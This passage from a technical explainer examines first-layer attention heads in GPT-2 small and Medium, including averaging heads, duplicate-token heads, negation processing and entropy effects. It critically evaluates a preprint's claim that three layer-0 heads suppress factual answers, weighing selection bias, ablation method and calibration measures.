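where $u_h(t)$ is the vector that head $h$ writes for token $t$. Each token thus has one fixed vector $g(t)$, and the heads add these vectors up with weights that fade with distance. This is close to a "bag of tokens", a summary that records which tokens occur but not their order.

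For example, suppose the kernel falls by about 2% per token, and a neuron in MLP0 receives +6 from British spellings, −6 from American ones and 0 from other words. These numbers are invented, but GPT-2 small does have a neuron that responds to the difference between British and American spellings.

| Token | Their | favourite | colour | was | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.192 | 0.196 | 0.200 | 0.204 | 0.208 |
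| Effect on the neuron at full weight | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted effect | 0 | 1.18 | 1.20 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 2.38. With "favorite color" it would be −2.38, and with "favourite color" about zero. Swapping "favourite" and "colour" leaves the total unchanged, although the sentence no longer makes sense.

The same insensitivity to order limits how selectively these heads could suppress a factual answer. Compare "The capital of France, not Italy, is" with "The capital of Italy, not France, is". The tokens are the same, but the right answer is "Paris" in the first prompt and "Rome" in the second. Suppose that "France" lowers the logit of "Paris" by 1 at full weight and the other words have no effect on it. With the same kernel, the heads lower the logit of "Paris" almost equally in both prompts, by 0.109 where it is the right answer and by 0.116 where it is wrong.

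Many experiments place a special marker at the start of the text, and GPT-2 small's averaging heads attend to this marker so strongly that it dilutes their summary for about the first 50 tokens. On a five-word prompt, much of their output could then be the marker's own vector, which would make the same contribution to every prompt. That contribution may be too small to matter, since Kamoda and colleagues cite a finding that the start marker's value vector in GPT-2 Medium is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. If that holds in the first layer, heads write almost nothing when they attend to the marker.

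### Testing the bag of tokens on neurons

Gibson used the approximation to predict which neurons in MLP0 respond to the general character of a text. He took the denominators from one "calibration text" with an average share of function words. He used the weights to compute how strongly each vocabulary token would push each neuron through the six heads, with "the" as the current token. He kept the neurons for which at least 20 tokens had a large effect, a rule he set to select at least 100 neurons.

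Most of these neurons correspond to a recognisable topic or style. Neuron 508 responds to words about astronomy, neuron 1710 to religious text and neuron 1498 to code. Neuron 704 receives positive contributions from "favourite", "colour" and "London" and negative ones from "favorite", "color" and "Texas". This neuron was inactive on the calibration text, so the method can find neurons for kinds of text it never sampled. Some neurons were less clear because their lists consisted only of odd word fragments.

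To measure the error, Gibson ran the model on 1,000 random web texts and compared the six heads' predicted and actual contributions to each neuron. Across neurons, the median correlation was 0.95 and the median share of variance left unexplained was 14%. A correlation of 0.95 leaves about 10% unexplained even after the best rescaling, so some of the error is probably a consistent mistake in size or offset. Gibson reports a small systematic bias of this kind that he can't explain. On the Bible, which has an unusual share of function words, the approximation consistently underestimated the input to neuron 1710.

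These results are good evidence that the six heads mostly supply a summary of the surrounding words, but more limited evidence about single predictions. Gibson replaced the current word with "the" at every position he measured, so the error could be larger when the current word is "is". He also selected the neurons for their sensitivity to these heads, and measured the heads' input to those neurons rather than the heads' effect on the logits.

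However, a first-layer head could plausibly have an indirect effect through these neurons. If the head helps MLP0 detect an encyclopaedia article, removing the head could change which answers later layers promote, even if the head's direct scores for those answers are zero.

### Repeated tokens and the Mary and John circuit

Wang and colleagues found a circuit for sentences about Mary and John in which the S-inhibition heads rely on duplicate-token heads. A duplicate-token head attends from the second "John" to the first and writes a signal that the name has occurred before. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind points out that GPT-2 small has a duplicate-token head in layer 0.

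Such a head detects only that "John" is repeated, not that it is the wrong answer. Later heads use that signal to make the model less likely to output the name. Other heads could use the same signal to continue a repeated phrase, which would raise the token's logit. Even a complete description of what a first-layer head detects may therefore not be enough to tell whether it helps or hurts a given answer.

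### Inspecting the heads with sparse autoencoders

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) supports a similar conclusion using a different method. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few "features" from a large learned set. People can then interpret a feature by looking at the texts where it is active. For each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, the researchers ranked features by how strongly the autoencoder's weights tie them to that head, then manually inspected the top ten.

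In layers 0 to 3, most of these features responded to single tokens or to pairs of adjacent tokens. Others responded to specific verbs and fragments of names, and some tracked context over short or long distances. In L0H8, one of the averaging heads, six of the top ten features tracked context, including one for text about cars. More abstract features appeared mainly in the middle layers.

Ten features are a small sample, and a feature's rank shows only its link to the head, not its effect on the model's predictions. The inspection also suggested that more than 90% of the heads have several roles. A label such as "averaging head" is therefore best read as a description of the head's most visible behaviour, and the head could still have a smaller, separate effect on factual answers.

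### How local is early processing?

A Google DeepMind team tested whole layers instead of single heads. If early layers process mainly recent tokens, deleting all but the last few tokens should barely change the residual stream in those layers. The team compared the stream for full texts from the Pile, a large public collection, with the stream for only the last five tokens.

They measured the cosine similarity between the two streams, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. They subtracted the average stream first, because stream vectors tend to point in similar directions anyway. The similarity was highest in early layers and fell gradually until about layer 10. But it was below 1 even in the early layers, and it usually wasn't close to 1 even when they kept ten tokens instead of five.

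The first layer already brings in substantial information from nearby words. When the team kept only the current token and the start marker, the similarity was much lower than with five tokens, even just after layer 0. If the stream stayed similar just because each layer's update to the current token's vector is small, removing the nearby words would have made little difference.

With ten tokens of context, the similarity just after layer 0 was extremely high for ordinary words and word fragments, lower for common words such as "the" and "is", and lowest for punctuation. One possible reason is that the model must combine a fragment with its neighbours before it can do much else with it, whereas at a comma or a common word it can already start collecting information from further back.

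This fits a first layer that has both local heads and averaging heads, although the streams also include the MLP's output. It also matters for factual prompts that end in "is", since long-range information seems to reach words like this early. However, all the text in a five-word prompt is local.

### L1H5 and suppressed attention

L1H5, a head in the second layer of GPT-2 small, is one reason to use the word "suppression" carefully. It attends from a word to different words of the same kind. For example, "cat" attends to "dog" and "horse", and "red" to "green" and "blue", but "cat" does not attend to itself or to other copies of "cat". If the text contains no related word, the head attends to the start marker.

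The explanation lies in the head's $W_{QK}$ matrix. Its symmetric part can reproduce the behaviour alone, and 33 of that part's 64 eigenvalues are negative. Two dimensions are enough to show the effect. Let "cat" be (1, 1) and "dog" be (1, −1), with eigenvalues 2 and −1 along the two axes:

$$\text{cat–dog: } 2(1)(1) - 1(1)(-1) = 3, \qquad \text{cat–cat: } 2(1)(1) - 1(1)(1) = 1$$

The features that the two animals share raise both the score of the pair and the score of a word with itself. The dimension in which they differ raises the first score but lowers the second. An intervention on the real head supports this account. Shrinking the negative eigenvalues made tokens attend to themselves more, while the groups of related words remained.

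All of this concerns which tokens L1H5 attends to. Attending less to "cat" doesn't by itself lower the logit of "cat" as the next word, which depends on the OV circuit and on later layers.

L1H5's attention pattern also depends on the output of MLP0, which first-layer heads don't receive, as well as on the token embeddings. Replacing the output of the first layer's attention heads with its average barely changed the pattern, so even a head in the next layer can be nearly independent of them.

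### Rotary models and GPT-2 Medium

Many newer models, including the Pythia models, use rotary position encoding. They rotate each head's query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position, rather than adding position vectors to the residual stream. The first layer therefore reads only token embeddings, and position affects only where its heads attend.

First-layer heads are harder to describe in rotary models than in GPT-2. A GPT-2 head that attends more to one token than another does so to roughly the same degree throughout the text, while in a rotary model that preference can change with position. Gibson gives the example of a head that finds duplicates at even positions and does something else at odd ones. After a preliminary look at Pythia, he couldn't rule out such behaviour.

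Averaging should still be possible in rotary models, because some parts of the query and key rotate so slowly that nearby positions look almost alike. This suits a head that attends broadly, but it doesn't show that rotary models contain averaging heads. The six-term analysis by Kamoda and colleagues also transfers only partly, because some of its terms come from bias parameters that recent models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2 leave out.

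GPT-2 Medium is much more similar to GPT-2 small and also has learned position vectors, so the same decomposition should apply to it. But head labels don't carry over between models, so neither decomposition shows whether the three heads in the preprint join word pieces, detect repetition, average the text or do something else.

Applying the method in Gibson's paper to GPT-2 Medium would give the kernels of the three heads, the tokens they favour and the MLP0 neurons they influence most. This should take little compute, because the paper's experiments took less than ten minutes in total on a single graphics processor.

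## What is the evidence that three first-layer heads in GPT-2 Medium suppress factual answers?

The evidence comes from one study, *Layer-0 Suppressors Ground Hallucination Inevitability*, by an independent researcher. The paper is on Zenodo, which hosts papers without peer review, and its record lists no journal or conference. The figures here come from the short abstracts on its Zenodo records, and the full paper may answer some of the questions they leave open.

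In the main experiment, the author ran GPT-2 Medium on short prompts with and without the outputs of three first-layer heads (L0H2, L0H4 and L0H7). The prompts came from four kinds of probe, or test set: factual, negation, counterfactual and logic. Removing the heads' outputs raised the logit difference (LD) between the right answer and the alternative by about 0.40 to 0.85, depending on the probe. Several further experiments support or extend this one.

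| Experiment | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Comparison with random heads | The effect is beyond the 99th percentile |
| Path patching from L0H2 | About 67% of the head's effect passes along a route from layer 0 to layer 11 |
| Steering along an OV direction | LD changes smoothly, and other probes don't get worse |
| Mistral-7B | L0H22 and L0H23 act as suppressors, and another head opposes them on logic tasks |
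| Pythia | Early layers contain components that strongly dampen variance |

The abstracts give no examples of tokens that the heads raise or lower, and they don't report the right answer's logit separately from the alternative's. "Suppressor" here therefore means only that LD rises when the heads are removed. This could also happen if the heads raise the alternative's logit instead of lowering the right answer's.

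### What changed between versions

The abstract of version 1.0 covers the ablation on single-token answers, the path patching and an unspecified variant of the heads in Mistral-7B. By version 4, the author had added the random-head comparison, confidence intervals, scores for answers of several tokens and the steering experiment. Version 5 has the same abstract as version 4. Version 6, the latest, adds the Pythia result and repeats the GPT-2 experiments on Nvidia hardware, whereas versions 4 and 5 relied on a Mac. All four records are dated 29 or 30 October 2025, and version 1.0 has the later date, so the dates don't show how far apart the revisions were.

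The rise in LD and the 67% figure are the same in all these versions. Agreement between two kinds of hardware makes a numerical fault unlikely, but both runs use the same trained weights. The confidence intervals come from resampling prompts, so they measure how much the result depends on the choice of prompts. Neither check tests whether a GPT-2 Medium trained from another random starting point would contain such heads.

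The abstracts of versions 4 and 5 limit the findings to decoder-only models and short prompts. In version 6, the author drops the sentence stating this limit and claims, based on the Mistral and Pythia results, that the pattern generalises.

### Choosing three heads out of sixteen

The first layer of GPT-2 Medium has 16 heads, which gives

$$\binom{16}{3} = \frac{16 \times 15 \times 14}{3 \times 2 \times 1} = 560$$

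possible trios. A rank beyond the 99th percentile would put this trio among the top five. How impressive that is depends on how the author found it, which the abstracts leave out. If the author tried many combinations and kept the one that raised LD most, it was bound to rank near the top. Some trio has to be the best of 560, even in a model where no head has anything to do with facts.

A large effect wouldn't be surprising after such a search either. Suppose that removing each head changes LD by a random amount, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and that the effects of several heads add up. A trio picked at random would then have an average effect of 0, but the three highest of 16 random draws would add up to about 0.81 on average, which is close to the top of the range in the preprint. The 0.2 is invented, so the example shows only that a search can turn modest differences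 between heads into a large total, not that the preprint's result is due to chance.

The search may also have been wider. If the author didn't fix the size of the group in advance, there were 65,535 possible groups of first-layer heads. The author mentions a theoretical argument for expecting a bottleneck. That argument could justify looking in layer 0 first, but it is hard to see how it could single out heads 2, 4 and 7.

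The random-head comparison is more useful against another objection, that removing any three first-layer heads would raise LD by as much. It suggests that removing three random heads wouldn't. A stricter comparison would use heads whose output vectors are about as long as those of the original three, because longer outputs disturb later layers more.

The usual remedy for the selection problem is to choose the heads on one set of prompts and measure their effect on another. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-2 small in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, ranking heads on 938 sentence pairs and testing the highest-ranked on 402 others. The four probes in the GPT-2 Medium preprint would allow a stronger test. If the author chose the trio on the factual probe alone and it also ranked in the top 1% on the other three, selection would be a poor explanation for those rankings.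 Resampling the prompts used in the search wouldn't help rule out selection, since the trio would already have an advantage on those prompts.

### One trio or three suppressors?

Removing three heads together also can't show what each one does. If removing each head alone changed LD by +0.6, +0.3 and −0.1, and these effects added up, removing all three would raise LD by 0.8 even though the third head helps the right answer. The real effects may not add up.

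*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where two components push the output in opposite directions, so removing either one changes the output but removing both does not. To guard against such cancellation, the researchers test many combinations of removals, including some that an optimiser selects to do as much damage as possible.

They split the weight matrices of a small four-layer language model into 38,912 simple parts, about 10,000 of which were in use. At a typical position in a text, about 205 of these parts mattered to the output. The parts in the attention layers usually spanned several heads. This partly supports the preprint's idea of a "coalition" of heads, but it also means that three whole heads may be the wrong unit to study. Each head could contain a small part that affects factual answers and a larger part that does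 something else.

The evidence for GPT-2 Medium needs to include at least the effects of all seven combinations of the three heads: each head alone, each pair, and all three together. The abstracts report an effect for all three together and mention a separate effect of L0H2, but don't give the size of L0H2's effect.

### What zeroing removes

The abstract of version 1.0 describes the ablation as zeroing the heads, and the later abstracts don't mention a different replacement value. Zeroing also deletes a head's constant output, part of which is easy to calculate in GPT-2.

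The vector that a head reads at position $j$ comes out of LayerNorm, so it consists of a part $n_j$ that depends on the text and a learned offset $\beta$ that doesn't. GPT-2's heads also have a bias $b_V$, a learned vector that each head adds to the values it reads. With $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$ and attention weights that sum to one, the head's output is

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\big((n_j + \beta)W_V + b_V\big)W_O = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, n_j W_{OV} + (\beta W_V + b_V)W_O$$

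The last term does not depend on the tokens, positions or attention weights, so it is the same at every position in every prompt. The rest of the model was trained with this term present. Zeroing the three heads removes three such vectors at every position where the intervention applies.

Models can be sensitive to changes of this kind. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) compares the final hidden states of several pretrained models on 100 sentences before and after changes to their attention biases, such as setting them to zero. The key bias was redundant, as the mathematics predicts, but the models were very sensitive to changes in the value bias. These changes applied to every attention module in a model, so they were much more drastic than removing three heads.

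The random trios in the preprint also lose their constant outputs, so comparing against them controls for the average disturbance but not for differences between heads. L0H2, L0H4 and L0H7 might have unusually large constant outputs, or constants that happen to suppress the right answers in these probes.

Two tests that need little compute would distinguish these possibilities: deleting only the first term of the equation while leaving the constant in place, and mean ablation, which also preserves any regularity in the head's input from ordinary text. If LD still rose by 0.40 to 0.85, the effect would depend on the prompt. If the rise disappeared, the heads would be acting as a fixed bias, which could still lower the logits of right answers but couldn't vary with the question.

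### What a higher LD means on each probe

The rise on all four probes appears to be the preprint's best evidence, because it suggests that the heads affect right answers generally, not just one set of words. How far this holds depends on which words count as right and wrong, and the abstracts contain no example prompts.

Suppose the factual probe compares "Paris" with "Lyon" after "The capital of France is", and the negation probe compares the same two words after "The capital of France is not", where "Lyon" is a correct continuation and "Paris" is wrong. If removing the heads raised "Paris" relative to "Lyon" by 0.5 in both prompts, LD would rise by 0.5 on the factual probe and fall by 0.5 on the negation probe. LD could rise on both only if the effect of the heads reversed after "not". That would be surprising, although later layers could in principle produce the reversal.

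Alternatively, the two probes may not mirror each other. If the right answers were mostly rare or capitalised words and the wrong answers mostly common ones, a fixed push towards common words would lower LD on all four probes. The heads would then appear to suppress factual answers while responding only to a difference in vocabulary. Swapping the right and wrong words within each probe, and changing the prompts to match, would test this.

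The starting values of LD also matter, because crude damage to the model can raise a negative LD. Negative values are most likely on the harder probes. According to *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, GPT-2 small performs close to chance on synthetic logic tasks and relies on which words are present. GPT-2 Medium is larger and may do better. If it doesn't, a higher LD on the logic probe reflects a shift in its preferences between words rather than better reasoning.

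In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) document a case in which switching off attention improves answers. They built 648 pairs of prompts that differ only in a negation, and recorded whether each model gave the right answer a higher logit than the alternative. Mistral-7B favored the right answer for 96.3% of the positive prompts but only 45.2% of the negated ones. For example, models tend to prefer "bird" after "An animal that cannot fly is a".

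They then restricted attention from a chosen layer onward, so that the current token could attend only to itself and the first token in the text. This raised accuracy on negated prompts to 65.9% in Mistral-7B and from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. Four other models also improved. These figures are for the best starting layer in each model. Selecting that layer could inflate the results, but it is unlikely to explain gains as large as 17 and 21 percentage points. The best layer was always in the second half of the model.

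Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to "shortcut" heads, which promote words associated with flying whether or not the prompt contains "cannot". Removing these heads helps the right answer because they raise the score of a wrong one. Heads that lower the right answer's score would have the same effect on LD. A first-layer head in GPT-2 Medium could supply information that later layers use for a shortcut.

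### Where GPT-2 processes negation

Al Mofael and colleagues studied negation in GPT-2 small and placed it in layers 4 to 6, well away from the first layer. They wrote 12,000 pairs of sentences that differ only in a cue such as "not", "never" or "can't". For each pair they compared the log-probability of one target word $t$ after the affirmative beginning $a$ and after the negated beginning $n$:

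$$\mathrm{NES} = \log P(t \mid a) - \log P(t \mid n)$$

To find the components behind the Negation Effect Score (NES), researchers used sentences about abilities, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump". They ran the model on the affirmative beginning of a sentence, saved a layer's attention output at the last token, and inserted it into the run on the negated beginning. The score changed most for layers 4 and 5. When they repeated this for single heads, L5H11 and L4H4 stood out.

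They then zeroed the highest-ranked heads on the held-out pairs. NES rose for all five forms of negation they tested, while zeroing random heads had little effect. But on xNot360, a public set of 360 sentence pairs, the same intervention lowered the average score from 0.762 to 0.755. That corresponds to a drop of about 0.7% in the ratio of the two probabilities, which is too small to support much of a conclusion.

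The direction of these effects is hard to interpret even on the study's own sentences. Al Mofael and colleagues count a positive score as a failure to respond to negation. But if the target is "France" in "Paris is the capital of France", a model that takes "not" into account should give "France" a lower probability after "Paris is not the capital of", and the score should be positive. The sentences about capitals averaged 2.04, and all of them scored above zero. On this reading, GPT-2 small responded to the negation every time, whereas they report a failure rate of 100%. The choice of target matters less for the finding that layers 4 to 6 are important than it does for the direction of the effects.

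This result doesn't contradict the preprint. Al Mofael and colleagues changed heads only at the last token, so they couldn't detect a first-layer head that acts by writing at an earlier position, such as the position of "not". Their search also relied on patching, which can't detect a head whose output is constant.

Other studies of negation give a wide range of locations:

| Source | Model | Where negation matters |
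|---|---|---|
| 0xsoftboi | GPT-2 small and two others | Layers 0–2 |
| Al Mofael and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Layers 4–6 |
| *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* | GPT-2 | Layers 8–11 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B | Around layer 14 of 32 |
| *How Language Models Compute Negation* | Gemma-3 and Qwen3 | Middle to late layers |

*Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* studies sentiment, where "not" has to reverse the tone of a phrase, whereas *How Language Models Compute Negation* studies facts. The second paper describes a process with several stages, in which the model first combines the negation with information about the relation, such as "capital of", and later passes the result to the final position.

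The experiments by Zhou and colleagues also suggest the order in which the model processes negation. By layer 4, a simple classifier reading the residual stream at the end of a phrase could tell almost perfectly whether the phrase was negated, so early heads must already have carried information about "not" to that position. Attention around layer 14 then moved a representation of the negated phrase to the last position. In more than 80% of examples, the attention output promoted words related to the negated concept, such as "solid" for "not gas". In more than 30%, it also suppressed words related to the original concept.

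First-layer heads could therefore affect a negation probe by carrying "not", without deciding the answer. Removing them should then make answers worse, but the preprint reports an improvement. A personal blog post by 0xsoftboi, *the model reads not it just cant use it*, offers a possible explanation. In 7 of 12 cases across three models, adding a negation had no effect on the original answer or made it more likely. The suggested reason is that "not" often appears near true statements in training text. If GPT-2 Medium treats "not" as a cue for the original answer, a head that carries "not" would make answers worse on a negation probe, and removing it would raise LD. Twelve cases are very few, and this wouldn't explain a rise on the factual probe, where the prompts presumably contain no negation.

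### The route to layer 11

The author attributes about 67% of L0H2's effect to a "specific" route from layer 0 to layer 11, the twelfth of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers. Every first-layer effect passes through that point, so the figure is informative only if the patched route was narrow.

| What the patch replaced | What 67% would mean |
|---|---|
| The stream after layer 11, at every position | Not possible, because the result would be 100% |
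| The stream after layer 11, at the last position only | About two-thirds of the effect has reached the last position by then |
| One direction in that stream | About two-thirds of the effect lies along the direction, if it also works on new prompts |
| What layer 11 itself adds to the stream | Layer 11 actively passes on about two-thirds of the effect |

The abstracts refer to a "residual pathway", which fits the second and third rows best. The second would be useful information about timing but would give layer 11 no special role. Information from earlier words in a five-word prompt has to reach the last position eventually, and it would be unsurprising if most of it had done so by the middle of the model. The third would be more interesting, because a single direction out of 1,024 would then carry most of the effect.

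Measuring the share at every layer would help to show whether layer 11 stands out. It wouldn't if the share rose gradually, for example from 60% at layer 9 to 75% at layer 13. Running the same patch for the other fifteen first-layer heads would show whether a share of 67% is unusual. The author reports the figure only for L0H2, so the other two heads may act by a different route.

The negation results are loosely consistent with a location in the middle layers. Layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 small are at about the same relative depth as layers 8 to 13 of GPT-2 Medium. L0H2 might feed components in those layers that combine the parts of a question, or it might equally have its effect before or after them.

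The author also describes the route as support for an early "attractor" that later layers don't fully undo. In dynamical systems, an attractor is a state to which a system returns from many different starting points. To find one, the author would have to disturb the stream in different ways and show that later layers bring it back to the same region. Measuring how much of one head's effect passes through layer 11 doesn't test this.

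Whenever removing a head changes the output, later layers haven't fully undone that head's effect. Measuring how much they do undo would require comparing the head's total effect with its direct effect, or following its output from layer to layer, as Janiak and colleagues did in GELU-4L.

### Steering along an OV direction

Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream at an adjustable strength, so an experimenter can look for a graded response, whereas ablation only switches a head off. The author took a direction from an OV circuit and reports that varying its strength changed LD smoothly without making non-target probes worse.

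Smoothness is weak evidence on its own. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, $\alpha$ is the strength and $g$ is the gradient of LD at that point in the stream, then for small $\alpha$

$$\mathrm{LD}(\alpha) \approx \mathrm{LD}(0) + \alpha\,(v \cdot g)$$

A transformer is a smooth function of its internal vectors, so moving along almost any direction changes the output smoothly. A meaningful direction differs from a random one in its slope, $v \cdot g$. In a stream with 1,024 dimensions, a random direction typically has about 1/32 of the steepest possible slope, since $\sqrt{1024} = 32$. If a direction from L0H2 had ten times the slope of random directions, that would be good evidence that the head's output is connected to the answer. The abstracts don't include this comparison or the strength of the steering.

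The lack of harm to non-target probes may be more informative, because crude damage would usually affect them. But removing the heads changes all four kinds of probe, so it is unclear which probes count as non-targets. If steering improved only the factual probe, it would be more selective than removing the heads, and the chosen direction would represent only part of what the heads do. Other probes can also remain intact simply because the intervention is weak.

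### Mistral-7B and Pythia

In Mistral-7B, the author found a pair of suppressor heads, L0H22 and L0H23, and another head that works against them on logic tasks. Mistral-7B is much larger than GPT-2 Medium and has a different design, so a similar effect there would be evidence that the pattern isn't limited to GPT-2 Medium.

However, the selection problem also applies to Mistral-7B, whose first layer has 32 heads and therefore 496 possible pairs. The author reports a pair of heads in Mistral-7B and a trio in GPT-2 Medium, and it isn't clear whether these group sizes were chosen in advance. The abstracts give no effect sizes for Mistral-7B either.

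Finding both heads is also closer to finding one unusual group than two separate suppressors, because heads 22 and 23 share the same keys and values. Mistral-7B saves memory by sharing these within groups of four neighbouring heads. The two heads therefore read the same information from each token and differ only in how they attend and how they write the result to the stream.

The opposing head makes the claim harder to test. If a first-layer head can be a suppressor or an "anti-suppressor" depending on the task, then the theory fits both heads that lower LD and heads that raise it, and any layer will have some of each. The theory would gain support if it predicted, before the ablation, which heads oppose the suppressors and on which tasks.

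In the Pythia experiment, the author looked instead for components that dampen variance, and found strong ones concentrated at what the abstract calls the first bottleneck. The abstract doesn't mention any change in LD for Pythia. A component can reduce the variance of a vector without changing the order of the candidate answers, just as dividing all logits by two reduces their spread but keeps "Paris" above "Lyon". The result may be relevant to how confident Pythia's predictions are, but it doesn't reproduce the suppression of factual answers.

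As of October 2026, no independent replication of the GPT-2 Medium result appears to have been published. The author ran the repeat on Nvidia hardware. A replication would be easy to attempt because the model's weights are public and the Zenodo record links to the author's code, a Python repository called tinyLab. An outside group could select the heads again using half of the prompts, then test them on the other half, replacing their outputs with averages instead of zeros and reporting the two logits separately.

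## Do these heads make the model hedge?

A language model can hedge by using words such as "maybe", by declining to answer, or by spreading its probability over many tokens. It can do one of these without the others. If a model is certain to say "maybe" or to reply "I don't know", its next-token entropy is zero. If it spreads its probability over twenty cities, its entropy is high, but it may still state the city it samples without qualification.

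The GPT-2 Medium preprint measures only the spread. The abstracts of *Layer-0 Suppressors Ground Hallucination Inevitability* report changes in entropy and calibration, but no hedging-word scores or abstention rates. In the version 1.0 abstract, the author already described the heads as trading factuality for hedging, but gave no entropy result. The version 4 abstract includes an entropy result and marks it as new.

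### The entropy and calibration results

When the author removed the three heads, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.122 to 0.091. The later abstracts also give an entropy change, ΔH, of −2.4 to −3.8 nats, with p < 0.02 compared with random first-layer heads.

The minus sign is confusing because the author writes that the heads "flatten output distributions", which would raise the entropy. The abstracts don't define ΔH, but the sign fits this description if ΔH is the entropy without the heads minus the entropy with them, the same order used for ΔLD. In the opposite order, the minus sign would mean that the heads sharpen the predictions. Removing the heads therefore almost certainly lowers the entropy.

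The fall in entropy is easier to grasp as a change in the effective number of choices, $e^H$, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same entropy $H$. A fall of 2.4 nats divides this number by about 11, and a fall of 3.8 nats divides it by about 45. If the model started with 90 effective choices, it would end with about eight or two, respectively.

A 3.8-nat drop in entropy is very large. Entropy can't be negative, so the intact model's entropy must have been at least 3.8 nats wherever it fell by that much. For comparison, GPT-2 Medium averages about 2.86 nats on ordinary web text.

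Entropy may well start higher on short factual prompts, mainly because the model is unsure how to phrase the sentence. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, found that GPT-2 small tends to continue "The capital of X is" with "safe" tokens such as "not". Suppose a model gives "Paris" 5%, "Lyon" 0.1%, and the rest to dozens of other ways of continuing the sentence. The distribution has high entropy, but the model has little doubt about which city is the capital. A fall in entropy could then mean only that the model has become surer of the phrasing.

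The improvement in ECE is also ambiguous, because ECE ignores the direction of the error. If half of a model's answers are right, an average confidence of 38% gives a gap of 0.12, and an average of 59% gives a gap of 0.09. Removing the heads could therefore turn an underconfident model into an overconfident one and still improve ECE.

The author reports that two other scores also improve, though the abstracts give no values. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability given to the right answer. Both improve when a model gives more probability to right answers, so an overcautious model can improve them without getting better at answering any question. For example, a model might pick the right one of two answers 80% of the time, always with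 65% confidence. If its confidence rises to 75% while its choices stay the same, its ECE falls from 0.15 to 0.05, its Brier score from 0.183 to 0.163 and its NLL from 0.55 to 0.51.

### Sharper predictions or more factual ones?

A general rise in confidence could also explain the higher logit difference (LD). Suppose that removing the heads does only one thing, which is to multiply every logit by a number $k$ greater than 1. Then

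$$\mathrm{LD}_{\text{new}} = k\,\mathrm{LD}, \qquad \frac{dH}{dk} = -k\,\mathrm{Var}(z)$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(z)$ is the variance of the original logits under the model's current probabilities. Since a variance is never negative, entropy falls as $k$ grows. The order of the tokens stays the same, and every LD moves away from zero. It rises where the model already favours the fact and falls where the model favours the alternative.

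The table compares this with real fact suppression for five invented prompts. In the third column, removing the heads multiplies all logits by 1.75. In the last column, removing them adds 0.6 to the right answer's logit on every prompt.

| Prompt | LD with the heads | LD after sharpening | LD after removing fact suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 5.25 | 3.6 |
| B | 2.0 | 3.50 | 2.6 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.75 | 1.6 |
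| D | −0.5 | −0.88 | 0.1 |
| E | −1.5 | −2.63 | −0.9 |
| **Average** | **0.8** | **1.4** | **1.4** |

The average rises by 0.6 under both explanations, which is within the preprint's range of 0.40 to 0.85. The two explanations predict different changes on every prompt, but the changes go in opposite directions only in D and E, where the model starts out wrong.

Sharpening could account for both of the preprint's results. If the probability of the $r$-th most likely token is proportional to $r^{-1.5}$ across GPT-2's vocabulary, the entropy is about 3.2 nats. Doubling every logit changes the exponent from −1.5 to −3 and lowers the entropy by 2.5 nats, to about 0.7. It also doubles the average LD, which would be a rise of 0.40 to 0.85 if the average started at 0.40 to 0.85. This distribution is an assumption, but the example shows that the reported numbers are compatible with a model that has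 become no better at distinguishing facts from falsehoods.

How the author chose the trio also affects how much the entropy result adds to the case for fact suppression. If the author picked these heads because removing them raised LD, and the model was mostly right on those prompts, the search would have favoured heads whose removal makes the model's predictions more confident. An unusual effect on entropy would then be a by-product of the selection.

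LD rose on all four probes, which is some evidence against pure sharpening, because sharpening would raise LD on every probe only if the average LD started out positive on each. If GPT-2 Medium usually prefers the wrong answer on the negation or logic probe, sharpening would have lowered LD there. The abstracts don't give the starting values.

The data from the existing experiment should be enough to settle this. For each prompt $i$, one can compare the change in LD with its starting value and fit a line:

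$$\Delta\mathrm{LD}_i = a + b\,\mathrm{LD}_i$$

If the effect is sharpening, $a$ should be about zero and $b = k - 1$ should be positive. If it is fact suppression of a constant size, $a$ should be positive and $b$ should be about zero. If it is crude damage, which pushes all predictions towards uniformity, $b$ should be negative. Counting reversals is a simpler version of the same check, because sharpening alone cannot turn a preference for "Lyon" into one for "Paris".

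A stricter control would keep the heads and multiply the intact model's logits by a constant chosen to match the ablated model's entropy. If LD, ECE and NLL improved as much as they do in the ablation, sharpness would be enough to explain the improvement. If the ablation improved them more, the extra improvement would need another explanation.

The explanations would be easiest to tell apart on questions that the model usually gets wrong. TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, is a possible source. In a student progress report from the University of Galway's *Summer Research Scholarship 2026* (2026), GPT-2 Medium preferred a false answer on 39 of 50 TruthfulQA questions. Sharpening would probably lower the average LD on such a set, unless the model was right by very large margins on the other 11, whereas removing heads that really suppress facts should raise it.

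### The hallucination theorem

The author links the heads to what the abstracts call the "hallucination inevitability theorem". Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an early version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They assume that the training documents are independent samples from a fixed distribution, and that each contains at most one arbitrary fact, which must be true. A fact is arbitrary if a model couldn't work it out from any rule, such as what a named person ate for lunch last Tuesday. The model then generates text without a prompt.

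Their argument starts with facts the model has never seen. The share of training samples whose fact appears exactly once is a good estimate of how often a new sample would contain an unseen fact. A calibrated model has to assign about that much total probability to statements of unseen facts. But it can't distinguish the true statements from the far more numerous false ones, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods. For example, if half of all training posts about lunch contain a fact that appears only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes.

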